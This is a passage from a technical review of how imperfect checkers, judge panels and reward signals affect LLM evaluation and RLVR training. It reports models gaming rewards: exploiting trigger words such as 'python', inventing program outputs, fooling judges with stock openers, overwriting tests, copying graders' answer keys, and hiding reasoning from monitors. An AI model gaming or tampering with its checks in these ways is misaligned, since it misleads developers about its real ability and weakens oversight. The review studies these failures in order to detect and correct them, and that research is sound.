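If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, because the third adds more wrong submissions than correct ones. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best. If it is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average, so the user shouldn't use the model at all. In the study's version of this last case, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model.

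The best number of attempts varied between models. When the penalty for a wrong submission was low, it was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Wrong outputs from stronger models

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and found that wrong programs written by stronger models pass the tests more often, which seems to contradict the finding about weak models. On HumanEval, α rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, α correlated almost perfectly with single-attempt accuracy.

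The two findings are compatible because they concern different probabilities. Stroebl and colleagues looked at the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and Iyengar looked at the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. Out of 1,000 programs by the weak model, 900 are wrong and about 14 of those pass, so 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. Out of 1,000 by the strong model, only 100 are wrong but 31 of those pass, so 3.3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

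A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, such as mishandling one unusual input, while a weak model's program may not work at all. A developer who measured α on the weak model and then switched to the strong one would expect 0.17% of accepted programs to be wrong, about a twentieth of the true figure. Gupta and Joshi report a larger shift for a model-based checker that had no reference answers. As the generator got stronger, the checker's α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. With α at 0.83, acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by at most 1.2.

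Resetting the threshold can sometimes correct for this. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two sizes of Llama model, using 19 reward models with fixed thresholds. The larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, this was true of only 9, about as many as expected by chance. This correction can't be used with a test suite that only passes or fails a program, because the suite has no threshold.

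### Majority votes

A user can ask more judges about the same output instead of asking for more attempts. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and votes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98%. By the same reasoning, a large panel of independent judges would make almost no mistakes, as long as each had a β above one half and an α below it.

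This result fails when judges share errors. Suppose each judge accepts a correct output with probability 0.9. Of the wrong outputs, 30% are convincing and pass each judge with probability 0.7, while the other 70% pass with probability 0.05. The average probability of accepting a wrong output, α, is then 0.245, well below one half. The table gives a panel's precision at a base rate of 0.5. The second column shows what the precision would be if every wrong output had the same 0.245 chance of passing each judge.

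| Judges | Majority vote, independent errors | Majority vote, shared errors | All must accept, shared errors | Correct outputs accepted when all must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 90% |
| 3 | 86.6% | 80.2% | 87.6% | 73% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 79.7% | 92.1% | 59% |
| 9 | 95.7% | 78.7% | 97.0% | 39% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 76.9% | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0% |

Three judges do slightly better than one, because together they reject nearly all the unconvincing wrong outputs. In a large panel, about 70% of the judges accept each convincing wrong output, so the majority always accepts it. The panel's α therefore rises to 0.3, while its β can rise only from 0.9 to 1. Iyengar shows that majority voting lowers the ceiling on success exactly when it multiplies α by a larger factor than β.

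Judges on MATH-500 came close to this case. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers, a third of which at least six of the eight had accepted. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised α from 0.507 to 0.534 and β from 0.931 to 0.955, so α rose by a slightly larger proportion. The extra calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed. Overall success changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, so the eight extra calls were wasted but did little harm.

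On GPQA, by contrast, voting helped. Voting over nine calls cut α by a quarter and raised β by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, it raised success by 4.8 percentage points. A developer can't tell from the judges' average accuracy whether voting will help, and needs to know how many wrong answers convince most of the judges.

### Requiring every check to pass

In the table, requiring every judge to accept catches far more convincing wrong outputs than a majority vote does, because each judge has a 30% chance of catching one and a single rejection is enough. But with nine judges, this rule also rejects 61% of the correct outputs.

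This method stops working when some wrong outputs pass every time. Suppose each check accepts 10% of wrong outputs, and 2% of wrong outputs fall in a *blind spot* that every check accepts. If all errors were independent, three checks would together accept 1 in 1,000 wrong outputs. With the blind spot and otherwise independent errors, they accept about 1 in 49, and adding more checks with this blind spot can't bring α below 2%. Under the odds rule, passing all of them can multiply the odds of correctness by at most 50. Precision therefore can't exceed about 98% at a base rate of 0.5, or about 34% at a base rate of 0.01.

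Adding checks can reduce precision. If each check also rejects 10% of correct outputs, independently of the others, then each added check lowers the share of correct outputs that pass, while the 2% of wrong outputs that pass every check still get through. At a base rate of 0.5, precision is 90% with one check, peaks at 97% with three, and falls to 95% with ten and 86% with twenty.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) develops a general theory of such series of checks, in which every wrong output has its own probability of passing. The wrong outputs that survive the early checks are mostly those with a high probability of passing, so later checks catch a smaller share of them. In one example, half of the outputs are correct before any checking. A check accepts every correct output and an average of 30% of wrong ones, and its verdicts on the same wrong output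 have a correlation of 0.3. Of the outputs that pass every check, 95.3% are correct after five checks and 98.2% after ten. Assuming independence would give 99.8% and 99.9994%.

Wrongly rejecting correct outputs lowers the ceiling on success, even if the generator can keep trying until something passes. The success formula gives this ceiling as pβ/s, which falls when β falls and α stays the same. Han suggests instead that such rejections would only require extra attempts.

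Han tested the theory only on simulated data, which also showed that blind spots are hard to detect. In one simulation, the checker accepted 10% of wrong outputs every time it checked them, which limits precision to 91% at a base rate of 0.5. In another, it accepted the same share of wrong outputs 97% of the time, which sets no such limit. The two simulations were almost impossible to tell apart with five verdicts on each output, and separating them took around fifty.

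### How much judges' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine language models from seven developers. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and recorded when each model was wrong. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes. For n judges with an average correlation r, it is

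n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which gives 2.18 for the nine judges. Even an unlimited panel with the same correlation would be worth only 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli calculated that judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. On two other sets of language questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

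The choice of questions may explain some of this overlap. A third of them came from those on which the annotators disagreed most, and a model that sides with a large minority of people isn't necessarily making a mistake. But Kohli found the equivalent of only 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. If wrong answers to a four-option question were spread evenly, two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a typical agreement rate of about 60% on one collection of benchmarks, and slightly more for models from the same company. The rate was also higher for more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option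 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Agreement between models is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, as with the second solver who often repeats the first solver's mistakes.

### Combining different checkers

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) gained much more from a large panel of checkers in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Their system, Weaver, takes 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B and scores them with 33 openly available judges and reward models. It gives more weight to the checkers it estimates to be more accurate and picks the answer with the highest combined score. They tested it on four sets of questions covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

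| Method of choosing an answer | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average of ten leading reward models, equally weighted | 69.1% |
| Take the most common of the 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Single leading reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

The equally weighted average did worse than a single reward model, so the gain can't have come only from using more checkers. The 33 checkers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points in how often they picked a correct answer, so it mattered a great deal how much weight the system gave each one.

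Weaver estimates the weights with very few correct answers to learn from. If two checkers err independently, both accept an output with probability

pβ₁β₂ + (1 − p)α₁α₂.

The developer can observe how often each pair agrees without knowing which outputs are correct, and can estimate p from labels for about 1% of the questions. With enough pairs, the developer can then find the values of α and β that fit best.

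Shared errors make checkers look better than they are under this method. Suppose two checkers each have a β of 0.8 and an α of 0.2, half the outputs are correct, and the two always accept the same wrong outputs. Both then accept the same 42% of outputs. Someone who assumes independent errors would estimate from this overlap that β is 0.91 and α is 0.09, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10 instead of the true ratio of 4.

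Kohli also tried weighting the judges, but this closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even when the method had access to the correct answers. Weighting probably helped less than it did in Weaver partly because Kohli's nine judges were about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36%, so there was little to gain from trusting some more than others. Weaver's task was also easier, since it only had to rank one correct answer above the wrong ones. Its gains shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added more checkers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

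It is unclear how well Weaver's results generalize. Its developers report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, but Weaver's combined score reached only about 43% in Iyengar's analysis of GPQA. This large difference may be partly because Iyengar used more questions and took the answers from an older Llama model.

A new checker is most useful if it catches what the existing ones miss. Han recommends changing the model family or the kind of evidence, for example by running a program as well as having a model read it. Kohli's judges came from seven developers, and that wasn't enough. (Some mathematical checks draw fresh random numbers each time, so even repeats of the same check are independent.) In the example with a 2% blind spot, one check of a different kind that caught 90% of those outputs would lower the floor to 0.2%, which no number of similar checks could do.

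## Training against an imperfect checker

Training changes the generator, whereas drawing more outputs or adding more checkers does not. A mistaken verdict during training can therefore affect everything the generator writes afterwards. The harm depends mainly on whether the generator can learn to cause the checker's mistake.

### How a verdict becomes an update

In RLVR, GRPO calculates each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward of 1 or 0, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero.

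If errors are random, we can work out how much they weaken this signal. Take a large group in which a share p of the responses is correct. The checker accepts a share s = pβ + (1 − p)α, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(s(1 − s)). Correct responses earn β on average and wrong ones earn α, so their average advantages are

- correct: (β − s)/σ = (1 − p)(β − α)/σ
- wrong: (α − s)/σ = −p(β − α)/σ

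The gap between the two is (β − α)/σ. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) write J for β − α, which statisticians call Youden's index. The table shows the effect of J when a quarter of the responses are correct.

| Checker | J | Average advantage of correct responses | Average advantage of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, α = 0 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| β = 0.9, α = 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.90 | −0.30 |
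| β = 0.5, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 0.3, α = 0.9 | −0.6 | −1.04 | +0.35 |

The second checker gives about half as strong a signal as a perfect one. The third gives no signal on average, and the fourth makes wrong responses more likely.

Rad and colleagues use this gap to model a whole training run. In their simplest version, p rises at a speed proportional to

(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Learning is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, because the groups then contain few correct or few incorrect responses to compare with the rest. If p is exactly 0, the generator produces no correct responses to reinforce. Otherwise, according to Rad and colleagues, any positive J eventually takes p to 1, and any negative J takes it to 0.

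They estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5. That holds for tasks the generator solves about half the time, but their formulas imply a longer delay late in training. If the checker never rejects correct responses, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the training time, so reducing it a hundredfold takes ten times as long. If the checker rejects even a few correct responses at random, the same reduction takes a hundred times as long.

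A checker can be good for training but poor for judging a single output, or the reverse. Suppose one checker has a β of 0.1 and an α of 0.01, and another has a β of 1 and an α of 0.5. Acceptance by the first multiplies the odds that a response is correct by 10, while acceptance by the second only doubles them. But J is 0.09 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and when half the responses are correct, the second gives a training signal about three times as strong.

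Rad and colleagues tested the rule by training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems and flipping verdicts at random. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The kind of error also mattered. With J at 0.3, according to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6% when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors. Based on the formula, this may be because wrongful acceptances make the rewards vary more than wrongful rejections do when most responses are wrong, and the algorithm divides by that variation.

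### Where the rule for random errors breaks down

Even the runs with a positive J ended below the run without checker errors, because real training stops after a fixed budget. A KL penalty can make this gap permanent. Gupta and Joshi note that, in Rad's analysis, training with such a penalty settles at a level that depends on J.

Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers reversed every verdict on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with no reversals. When they reversed the verdicts on half the questions, J was zero and the model failed to learn, as the rule predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with verdicts reversed on only 30% of the questions, where J was 0.4 and the rule predicts only slower learning.

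Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. J was zero for the random rewards, so they contained no information about the answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gain largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. One proposed explanation is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update strengthened the model's existing habit of code-style reasoning. Another is that the model had seen the test problems before. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but these results show that a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that the checker used in training was good.

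The most important limitation is the assumption that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong response. If acceptance depends on a feature other than correctness, the generator may learn to produce that feature.

### Errors that a generator can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and exploitable errors by adding faults to an exact checker. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four responses to each of 64 problems at every step, and then tested the models on new problems.

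| Fault added to the exact checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
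| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors did limited damage even at a rate of 50%. The "python" fault, which at first affected few responses, destroyed almost all of the models' ability to do the task.

No one could have predicted this from J, because the "python" checker accepted every correct answer. That made β equal to 1, so J could never be negative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are correct, and 50 of the 800 wrong ones contain "python". Then α is about 6% and J is about 0.94, so the rule for random errors predicts almost normal learning.

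In this example, training favours writing "python" over working out the sum. The mean reward is 0.25, so each accepted response has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The "python" responses always get +1.73. The other 950 responses, in which the model works out the sum, include 200 accepted and 750 rejected ones, so their average advantage is −0.09. Writing "python" every time is also far easier for the model to learn than getting every sum right. As "python" responses become more common, the checker accepts more of each group, and the reward for an honest mistake falls further below the group's average.

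When the rewarded word was "python", the models replaced the normal solution with something that looked like a program and made up its output. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. When the word was "Certainly", they began with "Certainly!" and then mostly solved the problem properly. Once nearly every response began that way, the checker accepted all four responses in a group, so every advantage was zero and the models stopped improving. Their improvement up to that point was smaller than it appears in the table, because the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% when it sampled its words less randomly. The "Certainly" run's 64.3% may therefore reflect only a modest gain in skill.

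Rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones, even when the model could learn to avoid the rejections. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the task, but later than usual.

### Frequency and conditional advantage

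To explain why triggers have such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage, calculated with an exact checker, of the responses that contain it. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be more accurate than the rest. The researchers tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, each in a separate OLMo run. These four show the pattern.

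| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase in working solutions |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve the problem without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in working solutions |

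Frequency matters because training can reinforce only what the model already produces. A phrase in 12% of responses appears about 30 times in every step of such a run, while a phrase in one response out of 10,000 would appear about 8 times in a full run of 300 steps. What spreads along with the phrase depends on its conditional advantage, which is whether responses containing it are usually better or worse than the others. If they are usually worse, the checker's fault reinforces bad habits while rewards for genuine successes discourage them, and the phrase is more likely to spread despite this if it is common. If they are usually better, the phrase spreads along with good solutions, even when it starts out rare, and the checker then accepts nearly everything before the model has finished learning.

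The same checker fault can therefore ruin training for one model and have no effect on another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so its results were the same as with an exact checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR (2026)* varied how common hacks were at the start of training. Acceptance rose while correctness fell when the starting level was 0.5, but both rose throughout the recorded part of training when it was 0.1.

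Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" fault unreliable. When the checker accepted wrong "python" responses only half the time, the models didn't exploit the fault and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to too low a conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on true correctness, not on how often the fault operates. Expected rewards explain the result better. A wrong "python" response gets an average reward of 0.5, while working out the sum gets an average reward equal to the model's accuracy, which starts at about 0.2 but can reach 0.9. The trigger therefore brings more reward only until accuracy passes 50%, and a rare trigger may not have spread by then.

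At 80%, honest work takes longer to become the better choice. In that run, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. At 100%, honest work can never earn more reward than the trigger. By the same reasoning, if a task is so hard that a model succeeds only one time in 20, the model could gain a lot by learning a trigger that works one time in five.

The pattern of errors matters as much as the trigger's reward. In another experiment, one version of the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, while others accepted only those above it or only those below it. The one-sided versions started with a lower α but led to worse results, probably because they taught the models to overestimate or underestimate. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held α fixed and varied how many of 64 problems shared the same acceptable wrong answer. A model learns something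 different from a wrong answer that is accepted on many problems than from one accepted on a single problem. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points, so a repair can't be judged only by how many errors it removes.

### Exploitable errors in real checkers

Egashira's triggers are artificial, but language-model judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock openers that introduce a solution without giving one got Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty responses.

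*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent whose reward came partly from a language-model judge. The agent learned to put strings that looked like increasingly complex code into its answers, which the judge wrongly accepted. Adding a general style check to the judge's instructions stopped this.

A checker that uses no language model can also be exploited. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains and must find a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. The checker tested only whether the rule labelled the listed trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

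To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. The red-car rule still works after renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each checker. With the original checker, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained with the renaming check showed almost no gap.

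They also tested existing models. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 184 answers that failed after renaming, and GPT-5 gave one. For GPT-5 mini, the number of such answers across 1,000 puzzles rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and over 80 at high. None of the eight models believed to lack RLVR training used the shortcut. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR, but two of the three OLMo models they tested had RLVR training and never used the shortcut. The third, OLMo 3.1, had longer training of the same kind and used it 13 times. RLVR may make such shortcuts more likely, but it doesn't always produce them.

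A real checker's false acceptances can also be hard to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe training on MBPP's original tests, which accept some wrong programs. The faulty tests inflated the reward but didn't change accuracy on other problems, and the amount of false acceptance did not grow over 800 steps. Perhaps the gaps in the tests differed too much between problems for the model to exploit many of them with one habit.

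### Why a more accurate checker can be a worse reward

Suppose checker A accepts 86% of correct answers and no wrong ones. Checker B accepts 97% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, and the wrong answers it accepts are all those that begin with a certain phrase. If half the answers are correct, A is right 93% of the time and B 98%. B also has the higher J. A developer who compared them on a fixed set of answers would choose B.

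This ranking was accurate for the fixed answers in the test, but training can reverse it by changing the answers. Under A, the generator loses some reward for correct answers, but it can learn to write them in a form that A accepts. Under B, it may learn to begin every answer with the phrase, which raises α from 1% to 100%.

Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which language-model checkers were more accurate than written rules on a fixed set of mathematics answers. When researchers trained a model against one of the fine-tuned checkers, the model's reward diverged from its true accuracy after about 450 steps. Written rules tend to reject unusual but correct answers, so a model trained against them loses some learning but has little to exploit.

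Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, also found that models did better when rewarded by rules than by a language-model judge. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 41.1% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with rules and 29.6% after training with the judge. A smaller Llama model scored 12.6% before either kind of training, 15.9% after training with rules and 8.7% after training with the judge. The comparison doesn't show that the judge was more accurate than the rules to begin with, so it is better evidence about the risk of judges than about the value of accuracy.

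A checker's accuracy still matters. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But further gains in accuracy do not always help much. One checker that was far more accurate than a widely used set of rules raised the trained model's performance by only 0.8 points.

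### Correcting the rewards

Cai and colleagues try to remove the effect of errors without changing the checker. If α and β are known, a developer can replace each reward r with

(r − α)/(β − α).

The *backward correction* adjusts rewards for the checker's errors so that a correct response receives 1 on average and a wrong one receives 0. If the checker accepts 80% of correct responses (β = 0.8) and 10% of wrong ones (α = 0.1), an accepted response gets about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. A correct response then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1. The correction becomes unstable when J = β − α is small, because it divides by J.

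Their *forward correction* needs only β. It gives accepted responses a weight of 1 − β and rejected ones a weight of −β, which are 0.2 and −0.8 here. The weights for correct responses average zero, and those for wrong ones average −J, or −0.7, so training reduces the probability of wrong responses. Developers can estimate β during training by having a second checker recheck a sample of the rejected responses.

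GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the rescaling done by the backward correction. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass that step. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. The algebra supports this, because when errors are purely random, ordinary GRPO already updates the model in the right direction on average.

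The corrections helped in practice. In one test, the checker's chance of wrongly rejecting an answer depended on the answer's format. A Qwen model's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6% with uncorrected training, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction and the second checker together raised the scores of the four models tested by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

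Neither correction can handle an exploitable error. Both use only the checker's verdict, so a wrong response that contains "python" receives the same 1.29 as a correct one. Gupta and Joshi add that the forward correction failed when wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

### Repairing the checker

A developer can look for exploitable errors in a checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends *fuzzing* the checker, which means feeding it many varied inputs to find wrong ones that it accepts. It also recommends comparing the verdicts of strict and lenient versions of the checker. These methods find only the kinds of fault that the search covers, but fixing a fault before training is easier than removing the behavior a model has learned from it.

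Another approach is to retrain a judge on examples that have fooled it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. A generator would probably be more likely to find these inputs if they were close to what it already writes.

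Some repairs close a whole class of exploits, as Helff's renaming check did for lists of names. To make such a repair, the developer must understand which property of a proper solution the shortcut lacks. That property is easy to state for a puzzle about trains but much harder to state for an essay or a medical answer.

Occasionally using a trusted checker avoids the need to identify the fault. Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker at one step in ten and the faulty one otherwise, and this turned most plateaus into delays. With the "python" fault, training still collapsed, and they had to use the exact checker at every second step to prevent it.

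Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The remaining trigger is less of a concern because once every response contains it, the faulty checker accepts the whole group, and the model learns only from the steps with the exact checker. The remedy requires a checker that the model can't also fool. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, models trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used as the gold standard.

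The evidence for all these remedies is thin. Only seven of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models. The wider literature also covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but on the same kind of arithmetic problem.

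### What gaming teaches beyond the task

Egashira's models learned to invent results as they learned to write "python", because the two appeared together in the rewarded responses. More worryingly, rewarding a hack may also strengthen a general tendency to disregard what developers want. *Wrong the Same Way* cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reward hacking in production training can generalise into broader misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour outside the tasks where the hacking began.

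One proposed countermeasure is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers instruct a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. The idea is that a model told to exploit a test is following instructions, so training is less likely to make it disobedient in general. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave misalignment in place but hidden, so that it appears only when the context contains certain cues. A model might then behave well on ordinary test questions and badly when a prompt resembles its training. Rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor that reads its reasoning carries a related risk. Training may favour gaming that the monitor misses, which Baker and colleagues (2025) call promoting obfuscation.

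Gaming can also pass from one model to another through training data. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that were first trained on worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained a hack. The models then went through reinforcement learning on a task where they could overwrite the tests. Two of them, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Selecting examples that were truly correct, rather than ones that had passed the tests, removed the inherited hacking.

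## When the checked system can reach its checker

The error rates discussed so far describe a checker that stays the same while the generator's outputs change. But a coding agent may be able to edit the tests that check its code, and a model with web access may be able to find the answer key. Such tampering, whether it alters the checker or only reads it, can defeat even a checker that never makes a mistake.

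### What tampering breaks

A checker's verdict depends on the output and on the checker's surroundings, such as the test files, the stored answers and the program that records the score. We can write V(x, e) for the verdict on output x when the surroundings are in state e. A developer who measures α keeps e fixed, and applying the measured α and β to new outputs assumes that, apart from chance, the verdict depends only on x. If the generator can change e, the measured rates may no longer describe the checker that gives the verdicts.

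Suppose a program checks 1,000 outputs, half of them correct, and accepts correct outputs at a rate β of 0.9 and wrong ones at a rate α of 0.01. Normally it accepts 450 correct outputs and 5 wrong ones, a precision of 98.9%. If the 200th output overwrites the program so that it accepts everything from then on, it accepts about 90 correct outputs and one wrong one from the first 200, then 400 correct and 400 wrong from the rest. Precision falls to 55%, although only one output tampered with the program. An exploitable error, by contrast, would have let through only the outputs that triggered it.

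Reading the checker causes different problems. When o3 copied the grader's precomputed answers, they were correct, and any check of the output alone would have accepted them, but they didn't show that o3 could do the task. If a model instead reads the tests and writes a program that stores the expected results, the program passes even though it is wrong.

A developer can detect some alterations to a checker by running the saved output through an untouched copy and seeing whether the verdict changes. This won't reveal whether the system read the checker, because both copies accept the output.

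### Learning from a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models an agent whose reward signal may be wrong in some situations, or states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. Taking more showers won't reveal the true reward, because the error is the same each time.

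If any combination of rewards and corruptions is possible, the robot can't learn what its owner wants. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both readings may be right, or both may be reversed. The robot observes the same thing in either case, so it must behave the same way. If it stays in the shower, it gets all the available reward in the first case and none in the second. It can guarantee at most half, by splitting its time equally between the two rooms. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that no policy's worst-case loss is less than half that of the worst policy.

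Knowing that corruption is rare may not help an agent avoid it. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that knows at most two states are corrupt and treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that seems best. But it could have observed the same rewards if that state were corrupt and had the lowest true reward. In that case, with 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent loses 99% of the reward it could have had. This is a worst case, and it would rarely happen if corruption were random. In the shower example, though, the corruption itself makes the state look attractive.

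The agent is stuck because it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. What Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback lets it learn about one state while in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. The table covers two states, at most one of them corrupt, with true rewards of 0 or 1.

| Type of feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
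|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state that is known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. If q is 3, seven states are enough, because at least four of them are not corrupt and must report the same reward.

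This works only if the corruption depends on where the agent is when it asks. If a person misjudges showers wherever the agent asks about them, the agent gets the same wrong answer from every viewpoint, as it would from judges that share a blind spot. And if any number of viewpoints can be corrupt, the agent still can't tell which answers are correct.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case where the agent can influence all its feedback. In the paper's method, a person approves or disapproves of an action chosen independently of the one the agent carries out. If the agent's action corrupts the feedback, the corruption therefore doesn't favor that action over others. The paper shows that this removes the incentive to tamper for a natural class of corruptions, though not for every kind.

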